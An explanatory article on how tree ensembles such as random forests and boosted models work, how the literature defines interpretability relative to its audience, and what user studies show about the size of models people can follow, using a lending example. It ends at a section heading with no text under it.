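# How interpretability depends on the audience, and why large tree ensembles are opaque

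## What are tree ensembles, and what does it mean to interpret a model?

A tree ensemble is a predictive model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, each a flowchart of simple tests on the facts of a case. The two main kinds are the random forest, which builds its trees separately and combines their outputs by vote, and the boosted ensemble, which builds its trees one after another and adds up their outputs. Lenders use tree ensembles to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and they suit most other predictions made from data in a table. Interpretability is how well a given person can understand what a model does, or why it gave a particular output. Tree ensembles are of special interest in the study of interpretability because a person can often read any one of the trees and still be unable to follow the whole model.

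### A single tree

Suppose a lender fits the following tree to its records of past loans (the numbers are invented):

```
Do debt repayments take more than 40% of income?
├─ no:  Two or more missed payments in the past year?
│       ├─ no:  approve
│       └─ yes: refuse
└─ yes: Is yearly income at least £60,000?
        ├─ yes: approve
        └─ no:  refuse
```

Each question is a node, the first question is the root, and the four endpoints are leaves. The conditions on the path from the root to a leaf, together with that leaf's prediction, make a rule. This tree therefore amounts to four rules:

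- If repayments take 40% of income or less and the applicant missed at most one payment, approve.
- If repayments take 40% of income or less and the applicant missed two or more payments, refuse.
- If repayments take more than 40% of income and the applicant earns £60,000 or more, approve.
- If repayments take more than 40% of income and the applicant earns less than £60,000, refuse.

An applicant who earns £80,000, spends 35% of it on debt and missed three payments last year is refused under the second rule because of the debt share and the missed payments. The tree also contains a test on income, but income doesn't affect this decision. Someone earning £20,000 with the same debt share and payment record would also be refused.

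A learning algorithm chooses these tests using data on past borrowers. It starts with all the borrowers in one group, tries many ways of splitting the group in two, and keeps the split that best separates those who repaid from those who defaulted. A common measure is Gini impurity, which for two outcomes equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of defaulters in a group. It is 0 when everyone in the group has the same outcome and 0.5 for an even mix. If 50 of 100 borrowers defaulted, the impurity is 0.5. A test that divides them into 60 borrowers with 15 defaults and 40 borrowers with 35 defaults leaves impurities of 0.375 and about 0.22. Their average, weighted by group size, is about 0.31. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each new group.

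If nothing stops it early, this procedure produces a deep tree that fits random quirks of its training data along with the real patterns. Replacing a few dozen borrowers in that data may change the first cut, and with it every cut below. As a result, the prediction for the same applicant varies widely from one training sample to the next, which statisticians call high variance.

### Random forests

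A random forest reduces the variance by averaging over many trees. Tin Kam Ho developed an early version in 1995, and Leo Breiman gave the method its standard form in 2001. It works as follows, where "features" are the columns of the table, such as income or missed payments:

1. From n past borrowers, draw n at random with replacement. Some borrowers appear twice or more, and about 37% do not appear at all.
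2. Grow a deep tree on that sample, but at every node let the algorithm choose its test from a small random subset of the features. With 16 features, a usual choice for a yes-or-no prediction is 4, the square root.
3. Repeat both steps with fresh random draws until there are B trees.
4. Run a new applicant through all B trees. Take the majority vote if the outcome is a category, and the average if it is a quantity.

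A short calculation explains why the method needs both randomness and numbers. Write s² for the variance of one tree's prediction and r for the correlation between the predictions of any two trees. The variance of the average is the sum of B variances and B(B − 1) covariances, divided by B²:

[B·s² + B(B − 1)·r·s²] / B² = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/B

The second term shrinks towards zero as B grows. The first does not contain B, so no number of trees can bring the variance below r·s². The random draws serve to lower r. If debt share predicted default far better than any other feature, trees with a free choice would nearly all test it first and would come out much alike. With s² set to 1, the formula gives:

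| Number of trees B | Variance if r = 0.6 | Variance if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.280 |
| 100 | 0.604 | 0.208 |
| 500 | 0.601 | 0.202 |

As long as r is below 1, every added tree lowers the variance a little, and the builder needs only more computing time. Forests therefore typically have a few hundred trees and sometimes several thousand, although most of the reduction comes from the first trees. At r = 0.2, going from 100 trees to 500 lowers the variance by about 0.006, but anyone who wants to read the model then has 400 more trees to read, and the calculation doesn't include that effort.

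Averaging also leaves the expected prediction unchanged, so it cannot correct for trees that are too shallow to capture the pattern in the data. For this reason, the trees are grown deep in step 2, and a forest usually contains many large trees.

### Boosting

Boosting builds its trees in sequence. Take a lender who wants to predict how many days late a borrower will pay. The first prediction is the same for everybody: the average, say 10 days. One borrower in the training data paid 30 days late, which leaves an error of 20. The algorithm fits a small tree to the errors of all the borrowers, and this borrower lands in a leaf where the average error is 16. The algorithm adds only a fraction of that correction, often a tenth, so the prediction rises from 10 to 11.6 and the remaining error is 18.4. The next tree fits the errors that now remain. In symbols, the model after m trees is

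F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ν·h_m(x)

where x is the borrower's data, h_m is the newest tree and ν is the fraction, known as the learning rate. For a yes-or-no outcome the trees add up to a score, the logarithm of the odds, and a fixed formula turns the score into a probability.

The trees in a boosted ensemble are usually much smaller than those in a forest, but each is harder to interpret on its own. A leaf in a forest contains a decision on the applicant, such as "refuse". A leaf in the 300th boosted tree may contain the number −0.02, which is a correction to the combined prediction of the first 299 trees and can't be interpreted without them. Choosing the number of trees also takes more care than in a forest, because a boosted ensemble will eventually start to fit noise if trees keep being added.

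Tree ensembles remain in wide use. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, gradient boosting (the usual form of boosting) accounted for 32% of all AI use cases, against 10% for the next most common type, the transformer networks behind chatbots. Tabular foundation models have since overtaken tree ensembles on accuracy. These are neural networks that train in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables and then predict the missing entries of a new table without further training. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports that on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, the best tuned trees rank more than 300 Elo points below all three sizes of its model. A gap of 300 means losing about 85% of head-to-head comparisons. The harder BeyondArena benchmark adds tables of up to a million rows and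 "grouped" tasks, such as predicting for a hospital absent from the training data. When *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in June, tuned trees and conventional neural networks still led on grouped and very large data. By October, *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) listed the best tuned boosted ensemble 19th of 41 methods on that benchmark overall. Tabular foundation models are no easier to interpret than tree ensembles. The largest model in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* has 214 million parameters, none of which corresponds to a condition like "income of at least £60,000".

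### Interpreting a model

Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* gives two definitions of the term. The computer scientist Tim Miller defines it as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. Been Kim and colleagues define it as the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. A person may be able to do one without the other. A clerk who has seen a thousand loan applications may predict most refusals without knowing what causes them, and an applicant may learn exactly why the lender refused one loan without being able to predict the next applicant's result. The literature calls the human in these definitions the explainee, the person who receives an explanation and should understand something from it. The explainee may be a loan officer, an auditor or the applicant, and whether interpretability differs among them is debated.

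In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that people want to interpret models because what a learning algorithm optimises, usually accuracy on held-out data, can differ from what matters once the model is in use. One of Lipton's examples is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept their risk low. The pattern would have improved the model's score on past patients, but a doctor who saw it written out could have objected.

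A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs, while a local explanation covers one output. For the loan tree above, the four rules together are a complete global explanation, and the second rule alone is a local explanation of one refusal. The local explanation is shorter but leaves out how income affects other applicants. In a forest of 500 trees, even one applicant's result comes from 500 rules, one per tree, so a local explanation can still be long.

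The explanation may be the model itself or something an analyst adds afterwards. A small tree can be read directly. For a large ensemble, analysts usually compute a summary after training, called a post-hoc explanation. In an early example, Breiman's permutation importance, the analyst shuffles one column of the table, so that each borrower gets someone else's income, and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. This ranks features by their importance to the model as a whole, but it does not show whether a high income helps or harms, or for whom. Shapley values explain single predictions by giving each feature a share of the credit for the output, averaged over all orders in which the features could be revealed. Among the firms in the Bank of England survey that used AI, 72% used some measure of feature importance and 64% used Shapley values.

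Another post-hoc method is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the predictions of the complex one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says that "explanation" in machine learning most commonly means a separate model of this kind, which should replicate most of the original's behaviour, and calls the term misleading. The match between surrogate and original, known as fidelity, is rarely perfect, and where the two disagree, the surrogate gives the explainee a false account of the model. Lipton is more sympathetic to explanations after the fact, because people explain their own decisions this way all the time, without access to the workings of their brains, and others still find the explanations informative.

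Rudin also notes that a model can be a black box either because its function is too complicated for any human to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Publishing the model removes only the secrecy. If a lender posted every tree of its forest online, applicants would have full access to the model, which is one common meaning of "transparency", but they would not be able to follow it. Lack of access can also limit understanding. In the Bank of England survey, 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used or planned to use, which the Bank attributes largely to models bought from outside suppliers.

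### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton uses "transparency" to mean some understanding of how a model works, not just access to it, and describes three forms.

**Simulatability** requires that a person can take the input and the entire model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The loan tree passes easily. Lipton points out that the requirement is ambiguous for trees, because the total size of a tree can grow much faster than the length of any one path. In a tree with ten levels of tests, checking one applicant's decision means reading only ten tests, but understanding the lender's whole policy can mean reading as many as 1,024 rules, one for each leaf. Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature, and that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers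 who want simulatable trees therefore have to constrain them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares models that are readable as built, caps the depth of its standard decision trees for this purpose.

**Decomposability** requires each part of a model (each input, parameter and calculation) to have its own intuitive explanation, as when a tree node stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The inputs must therefore be meaningful. A reader who does not know what component 7 measures learns nothing from the test "component 7 > 0.31". Lipton also warns that a part can seem clearer than it is. When a linear model predicts flu, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency, so a reader who takes the weight at face value may be misled. Every node in a random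 forest trained on ordinary loan data is decomposable in this sense, even when nobody could simulate the whole forest.

**Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Random forests fall in between. Their training procedure has four steps, and the variance formula explains why it works, but two runs on the same data with different random draws produce different trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* defines the same term differently, as a fully open mathematical path from input to output. Any forest meets that definition once its owner releases the file, whatever its size.

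Of the three, large ensembles most plainly fail simulatability, whose definition includes the phrase "reasonable time". Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude.

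## Why would interpretability depend on who is asking?

A model is simulatable only if a person can work through it in reasonable time, so whether it qualifies depends on the person. A loan officer, a statistician and an applicant would need different amounts of time for the same model, and would learn different things from it. Many researchers therefore hold that a model can be interpretable only relative to a particular audience. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines interpretability as the level to which an agent gains, and can use, the information in a system's explanations and the information the system provides about its workings. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for explanation methods, defines it as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding, where "meaningful" depends on the observer's task and background knowledge.

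How well people understand a model depends on what they know, how much they can hold in mind and what they want to find out, and people differ in all of these. If interpretability is how well someone can understand the model, it differs between people too. The dispute is about this definition, since hardly anyone denies that people differ. A researcher may prefer to keep the word for something in the model itself, such as its size or the constraints on its form, and treat the reader's difficulties as a separate problem.

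### What turns a readable tree into an understood one

The most explicit version of the relative view comes from Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*. They prefer the word "explainability", which they define as insights that lead to understanding, and they write it as a formula:

Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Background knowledge)

The vertical bar means "given", as in probability. Transparency refers to information about the model that is open to inspection, such as a drawing of a tree. Background knowledge covers both machine learning and the domain, in this case lending. Reasoning means drawing conclusions from that information in light of background knowledge. Either the explainee or the explainer, which may be a program, can do it. Sokol and Flach compare this to watching an object fall off a table. Everyone sees the same fall, but how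 well they understand it depends on how much physics they know.

They apply the definition to two decision trees. A drawing of a shallow tree, such as the four-rule loan tree, is both transparent and explainable as long as the explainee knows how to follow the branches and what the features mean. An applicant who doesn't know whether rent counts as a debt repayment can see every branch and still not know which one to take.

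A drawing of a deep tree is just as complete, but many explainees can no longer follow it. Sokol and Flach's remedy is to have an algorithm search the tree for a leaf that shares a parent with the applicant's own leaf but has a different prediction. In the loan tree, the applicant who earns £80,000, spends 35% of it on debt and missed three payments falls in a "refuse" leaf. The "approve" leaf next to it differs only in the answer about missed payments. The algorithm can therefore report that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had missed at most one payment and everything else had stayed the same. The report could be just as short for a tree with a thousand leaves, but it would explain only one refusal, and the rest of the tree would be as hard to follow as before. In a forest, the same search works on each tree, but changing one tree's vote rarely changes the majority.

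Sokol and Flach also distinguish understanding a model from being able to operate it. Someone who knows that a switch turns on a lamp has what psychologists call a functional mental model, while someone who knows about electrical circuits has a structural one and can apply it to other devices. Similarly, a clerk might simulate a model without error but have no idea why it takes that form. Sokol and Flach suggest testing for understanding as teachers do, by questioning the person who received the explanation, including on new cases.

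### Does everyone understand a small model?

In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue that the reader matters even when a model is small, because people don't understand it automatically. They discuss "ante-hoc" interpretability, meaning models that are readable as built, and argue that transparency is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. They cite Bell and colleagues, who showed people a drawing of a decision tree and asked which feature was the most important. People tended to choose the feature at the root, which is not necessarily the right answer.

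The loan tree shows how this mistake arises. Its root tests whether debt repayments take more than 40% of income. The table gives the tree's output for four applicants, each at two levels of debt:

| Applicant | Debt share 35% | Debt share 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Earns £80,000, no missed payments | approve | approve |
| Earns £80,000, three missed payments | refuse | approve |
| Earns £20,000, no missed payments | approve | refuse |
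| Earns £20,000, three missed payments | refuse | refuse |

For the first and last applicants, the answer at the root makes no difference. Like debt share, income and missed payments each change the result in two of the four combinations of the other two features. Debt share comes first because the algorithm split on it first, and by this measure it matters no more than the others.

In the second row, the applicant is refused at a debt share of 35% and approved at 45%, so more debt would have secured the loan. A person can trace all four rules correctly without noticing this, because seeing it requires comparing leaves on opposite sides of the tree. Recognising it as a fault also takes some knowledge of lending.

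Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, offers an explanation of why small trees can surprise their readers. Räz compares them with linear models, which have the form

f(x) = β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where β is a constant and each w is the weight on one feature. In such a model, one more missed payment changes the score by the same amount for everybody, so a reader who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. A tree allows no such inference. Missed payments decide the outcome for applicants with little debt and are irrelevant for those with a lot, and nothing in the left half of the tree would lead a reader to expect this. To grasp a tree, the reader has to take in how it divides up all the applicants, and then look at the prediction for each group. Räz concludes that linear models and trees are interpretable in two different ways, and that among trees only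 small ones qualify, because a tree of unlimited size can fit any finite set of data perfectly.

Räz identifies four things that affect how well people can grasp a model: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how curved the effect of each input is, and how strongly the inputs interact. These trade off. A small tree can contain interactions among several features and still be easy to follow, because each interaction is just a sequence of yes-or-no questions. For this reason, Räz doubts that any single scale of interpretability exists, even for simple models. This only partly supports the relative view, because Räz wants grasping to be something people can teach, acquire and check in one another, and does not make it depend on the individual. But the comparison undermines the idea that reading simple models takes no particular skill, since the habit that works for a linear model (learn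 one effect and apply it everywhere) gives wrong answers for a tree.

### What different people need to know

People also approach a model with different purposes. Tomsett and colleagues sort them into six roles according to their relation to the system. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes over these roles and asks what kind of question each person needs to have answered. A "what" question asks which output the system gives for which input. A "why" question asks how that behaviour relates to things in the world, such as an applicant's actual income. A "how" question asks about the process inside. In lending, the roles and questions look like this:

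| Role | In lending | Main question | Something this person needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Developers at the lender or a contractor | How? | Which internal variables turn the inputs into a risk score |
| Operator | Staff who enter the application | What? | In which format to type the date of birth |
| Executor | Senior staff responsible for the decision | Why? | That a score of 0.794 means fairly high risk |
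| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why? | Which factors led to the refusal |
| Data-subject | Past borrowers in the training data | Why? | Which of their personal data the system uses |
| Examiner | Regulator or ombudsman | Why? | Whether the system associates a foreign birthplace with high risk |

On this account, several of these people do not need to look inside the model. The applicant and the regulator want to know how the output relates to facts about people, which they could not learn from a complete list of the model's parameters. People in different roles also have conflicting interests. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an applicant may want to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may worry that an applicant who understands the system too well could game it.

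However, a person's role is only a rough guide to what they will understand. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that classifying people by role mixes up what they know with what they need. A doctor and a patient may both use the same diagnostic model to make decisions, so they share a role, but they need different explanations because the doctor knows more medicine. An auditor may want the same fine detail as a developer without having a developer's training. Zednik acknowledges that two people in the same role may differ in background knowledge, but sets these differences aside.

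Suresh and colleagues describe a person's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (theory from textbooks), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (experience that is hard to write down). Each kind can concern machine learning, the domain of the data, or the wider surroundings, which they call the milieu. Needs include long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and immediate tasks. For example, a loan applicant's goal might be to buy a house. Their objective might be to find out what stands in the way of a loan, and their task might be to check whether paying off a credit card would change the result.

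The separation matters because someone can be an expert in one area and a novice in another. Suppose a lender's model contains a test on postcode. A data scientist may know how the algorithm chose that test and see nothing wrong with it. An applicant from a district where banks once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, may immediately recognise the test's effect. A scale of machine-learning expertise would class this applicant as a novice, but Suresh and colleagues' scheme also includes the applicant's personal knowledge of the milieu, which the data scientist lacks. Experiments can test how much such differences change what people take from a model.

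### Opaque in principle and opaque in practice

Philosophers of science similarly define opacity relative to a person. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard definition, in which a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. The same model can therefore be opaque to a loan officer in January but not in March, after a training course.

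Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, calling a process *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most computer simulations are like this, because they run through so many steps so fast that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them.

Zednik applies these ideas to machine learning and defines "relevant element" more precisely as something the agent can cite to explain another element or the system's output. The relevant elements therefore differ between people. A developer may be able to explain an error by citing parameter values, but an applicant cannot use them to explain anything.

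Much depends on what "impossible" means. Zednik takes it to mean impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power. Humphreys also insists on the difference between what people can do in principle and what they can do in practice, and gives little weight to the point that people could in principle work out any simulation without a computer. A weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting.

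Suppose a random forest has 500 trees and each applicant passes through ten tests in every tree. To check one decision by hand, a clerk must make 5,000 comparisons and count the votes. Each comparison is no harder than seeing whether £80,000 is at least £60,000, but at five seconds each, they take about seven hours. A process is opaque in principle if no amount of extra time or memory would let a person know its relevant elements. The forest is not opaque in this sense, since a person with enough time and paper could inspect every step. But it is opaque in practice when the explanation is meant for an applicant with ten minutes at a bank counter, who cannot follow it with the time and memory available.

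Zednik expects explanation techniques to shift the practical limit by helping people make better use of the resources they have. However, Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that certain cases of opacity in simulation and machine learning do not arise from the agent's limitations. If so, specifying the agent would not account for all opacity. A forest is not an obvious example, because only the amount of work stops the clerk.

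Even seven hours of checking might not produce understanding, though. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, criticises Humphreys's definition on this point by imagining Susan, a super-scientist who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. Susan may still not grasp how the steps are connected, or be able to say what would have happened if one had been different. A clerk who had checked all 5,000 comparisons would be in the same position. The clerk could confirm the refusal, but might have to go through the forest again to find out whether one fewer missed payment would have reversed it. Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that it is difficult to know *and understand* why its outcomes arise, where understanding includes being able to reason about slightly different cases.

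Beisbart argues that scientists often can't rerun a simulation with changed inputs because it would take too much computing time, as it can for a climate model. This objection is weaker for a forest, which a computer can rerun in a fraction of a second. It is harder to say whether a person who gets answers this way understands the model. Beisbart leaves open whether a human and a machine together could count as understanding it. Some computer scientists define interpretability by how efficiently an algorithm can answer questions about a model's behavior, without reference to a human.

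### Interpretability as a property of the model

Rudin, a well-known critic of explaining black boxes after the fact, regards interpretability as domain-specific, Sokol and Flach report. On this view, a model is interpretable if it obeys structural knowledge of its domain, such as physical laws, additivity (each feature contributes separately to the output) or monotonicity (raising a feature can only push the output in one direction). In lending, a natural monotonicity constraint is that more debt, with everything else equal, must never improve an applicant's chances.

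The loan tree violates that constraint. It has only four rules, which nearly anyone can trace, yet it approves the high earner with three missed payments only when the debt share is above 40%. The tree would probably pass a test in which people work through its rules, but it would fail a monotonicity check, which a computer can run without human readers. This is an advantage of Rudin's approach, especially in high-stakes decisions, where the worst faults may be those that no reader notices.

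Sokol and Vogt object that this definition presupposes an audience of engineers and domain experts, who know which constraints belong in the model and can recognise that it satisfies them. A model may be interpretable to that audience and incomprehensible to everyone else. For instance, a lender could train a boosted ensemble of 2,000 trees under the constraint that more debt never improves the score. The constraint would hold for every applicant, but no one could follow the model. Rudin does acknowledge, as Sokol and Vogt note, that a transparent model can become overwhelmingly large, in which case people might see only the relevant part of it. Monotonicity and similar constraints are therefore better seen as guarantees about how a model behaves, since a model can satisfy them all and still be opaque in practice.

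In *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) treat interpretability as a static property of the model, high for a small decision tree and low for a deep neural network, and would like to give every model a score. They consider the audience only when they discuss explanations, which they think should fit what the explainee already knows. Their example is a 1983 BBC interview in which the physicist Richard Feynman, asked why magnets repel each other, replied that a proper answer depended on what the interviewer already knew. But they define an interpretable model as one that a human user can read and analyse part by part. Under that definition, a model can have a static score only if everyone has the same human user in mind.

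### Can a relative notion be used to compare models?

A regulator who wants to require interpretable models, or a bank choosing between two models, needs a score that does not depend on who is judging. Zhong's definitions do not provide one, and Zhong says explicitly that they are not measurement scales.

In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) warns that explanation becomes trivial if the person asking can decide freely, perhaps according to mood, whether an answer is good enough. Räz accepts that explanations have to suit their audience but argues that facts still constrain them. If an applicant asks which small changes would have reversed a refusal, a correct answer has to draw on where the model's decision actually changes, even if another answer feels more satisfying. For what people can grasp, Räz points to scientific explanation, where a community decides by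 consensus. The community can be wrong, but its judgement does not vary from one individual to the next.

Fixing a reference audience and a task makes comparisons possible. Publishers do something similar when they give a children's book a reading age, which describes the book relative to a group of readers. Beisbart's reference audience is average scientists who have set up a method and applied it for the first time. Opacity is then a matter of degree, and a method counts as opaque outright when its opacity exceeds a standard set by the context. *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, by San Pedro, also defends the idea that opacity comes in degrees. A financial regulator could set a similar standard for lending. It might require that nine out of ten loan officers with a month's training, given the model and ten minutes, can say correctly whether a specified change would reverse a refusal. The regulator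 could then compare two lenders' models on the same test.

Beisbart reasons that whatever average scientists find difficult, laypeople will find difficult too. If so, a model that is opaque to scientists is also opaque to laypeople. But a model that scientists follow easily may still be too difficult for most applicants. The postcode test, however, suggests that a model can be opaque to scientists but not to laypeople, if the laypeople have relevant knowledge that the scientists lack.

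The ranking of two models by interpretability may also reverse when the audience changes. A statistician may prefer a linear scorecard with forty weights to a tree with ten questions, because each weight shows a feature's effect on every applicant. An applicant who has never seen a weighted sum may find the tree easier. Testing one audience therefore ranks the models only for that audience. That is enough for a rule meant to protect applicants, as long as the people tested are applicants.

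## How large can a model be before people can no longer follow it?

No experiment has found a single size at which people stop being able to follow a model. Researchers have measured how quickly and accurately people use decision trees, sets of rules and linear models of different sizes. People usually get slower as a model grows, but how much slower, and whether they also make more mistakes, depends on the task. The same person may trace one applicant through a tree almost without error but struggle to find an unusual pattern in that tree.

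### Working memory

Working memory, the information people can keep in mind while using it, may limit how large a model they can follow. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that it holds about seven items. In 2001 Nelson Cowan put the number at about four, for tasks in which people can't rehearse or group the items. If each test in a tree took up one item, people could follow a tree of at most about four levels by Cowan's estimate, or seven by Miller's.

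Neither number translates into a limit on depth, partly because an item can be of any size. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of CIAFBINSA, which is hard to remember as nine letters but easy as the names of three American agencies. Psychologists call such a group a chunk. An experienced loan officer may similarly think of "high debt, low income" as one familiar kind of applicant.

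A reader does not have to memorize a decision tree, because it stays on the page. A clerk tracing an applicant's path through it needs to remember only the current node, so a path of twenty tests may take no more memory than a path of two. Comparing distant parts of the tree takes more memory. To notice that having more debt could get an applicant approved in the four-rule loan tree, a reader has to remember one leaf while looking up another.

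A measure of logical complexity comes closer to what a tree requires. Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, cite work by Feldman (2000) for the claim that people can understand rules with a Boolean complexity of up to 5 to 9, depending on their ability. Boolean complexity is the number of conditions in the shortest formula equivalent to the rule, counting repeats. The loan tree scores 4, because it approves an applicant when

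(debt share ≤ 40% AND at most one missed payment) OR (debt share > 40% AND income ≥ £60,000)

Nemecek and colleagues limit their own trees to a depth of four, partly because a tree of that depth can be printed on a sheet of A4. Each rule in such a tree has at most four conditions, but the tree can have 16 leaves, and a formula for all its approvals may be much longer than nine conditions.

### Counting the steps

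In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) measured how well people can work through a model by hand. They recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high-school education. Each person received a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that converts its weighted sum into a probability) and a small neural network, in random order. The models were trained on artificial datasets with two, three or five features. The features had names like "a" and "b", so knowledge of a subject could not help.

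Slack and colleagues first asked participants to work out a model's output for one input, which tests simulatability. They then changed one value slightly and asked for the new output. They compare these tasks to the work of a defence lawyer who wants to check a client's risk score and argue about how a small change in the facts would affect it. They analysed answers from the 930 people who passed a basic addition question and said they had fully tried to answer correctly.

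| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

All the questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would produce about 50% on either question and 25% on both. The 54% for neural networks after the change is not statistically distinguishable from guessing. Even the 77% for the tree overstates how many people could work out its answer, because some would have guessed correctly. If everyone who couldn't work it out guessed, about 54% of people worked it out and half of the other 46% guessed correctly. The same calculation gives 27% for logistic regression and 20% for neural networks.

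The layout of the models may explain part of the gap. Participants were given the tree as a flowchart, in which they could ignore everything off their path. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet with a blank for every multiplication and sum. Some spent more than half an hour on the neural network.

To compare models of different types and sizes, Slack and colleagues counted the operations that a computer performs when it runs the model on one input. At each test in a tree, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and chooses a branch, which makes three operations. At the leaf itself, it makes one more lookup and one more check. A path with d tests therefore takes

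3d + 2 operations

This gives 17 operations for a path of depth 5 and 32 for a path of depth 10, the two cases that Slack and colleagues work through. The loan tree needs 8. The count depends on the path, so two applicants may need different numbers of operations in the same tree.

As the number of operations rose, people took longer and their accuracy on trees fell. Accuracy on logistic regression and neural networks showed no clear trend, possibly because the counts for each covered a narrower range. People consistently failed on the largest neural networks, so Slack and colleagues tentatively suggest that people struggle with models that need more than 100 operations. But no tree or logistic regression in the study was that large, so people may have failed because of the type of model rather than the number of operations.

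If the ceiling did apply to trees, it would allow a path of 32 tests, which takes 98 operations. A full tree of that depth has more than four billion leaves, so the ceiling doesn't measure how much of a tree a person can take in as a whole. In a forest, the operations of all the trees add up, so four paths of ten tests would already exceed the ceiling. The count also measures a computer's work better than a person's. Checking whether a box is a leaf, comparing two numbers and multiplying two decimals each count as one operation, although people can see at a glance whether a box is a leaf and take much longer to multiply two decimals than to compare two numbers.

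### Depth, leaves and layout

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, varied the shape of trees more systematically. Their 69 respondents were students, university staff and researchers in computing. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish, a subject that everyone knew. All 69 people classified animals, and 52 of them went on to the other tasks:

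| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% |
| Say which features must change to move an animal into another class | 87.7% |
| Find an unusual property in a class, such as a bird that can't fly | 72.8% |

The depth of the answer in the tree affected difficulty most. When people classified an animal, greater depth significantly increased the time they took in 13 of 18 comparisons and the difficulty they reported in 16 of 18. The number of leaves mattered less, because someone classifying one animal can ignore most of the tree. The gap narrowed when people looked for unusual properties, because they then had to scan the whole tree. Neither depth nor the number of leaves had a statistically significant effect on the share of correct answers.

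Across 11 trees, people's average rating of how difficult a whole tree was had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with depth. A lender who wants a tree that looks simple should therefore remove leaves, but one who wants it to be quick to use should put the most common cases near the root.

For example, every applicant in the four-rule loan tree goes through two tests. Another tree with four leaves might have them after one, two, three and three tests. If 70%, 15%, 10% and 5% of applicants reach those leaves, the average is

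0.70 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.45 tests

Explanations are now shorter for most applicants and longer for 15%. Piltaver and colleagues propose scoring a tree by multiplying the depth of each leaf by a weight, such as the leaf's share of cases, and adding up the results.

The layout of a tree can affect how comprehensible people find it as much as its size does. Respondents compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one was much more comprehensible. On average, they preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92, and a drawing of a tree to a plain-text version of the same tree by 2.31. They preferred meaningful names for the features and classes to meaningless ones by 1.54.

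Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared trees with lists of rules and with decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions so that exactly one entry fits each case. Their participants, business students who had never used any of these formats, did best with the tables. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, report that larger models in this study led to more wrong answers, longer answer times and less confidence. Huysmans and colleagues took this as evidence of a threshold beyond which a model is of little practical use. However, the effect was weaker in parts of the study, and Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the students may simply have lacked knowledge of the domain.

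A full decision table also grows quickly, from 8 entries with three yes-or-no conditions to 1,024 with ten, unless the designer can merge some entries. So although decision tables worked best for small models, they may be the first format to become unmanageable as models grow.

### Longer rule sets and new concepts

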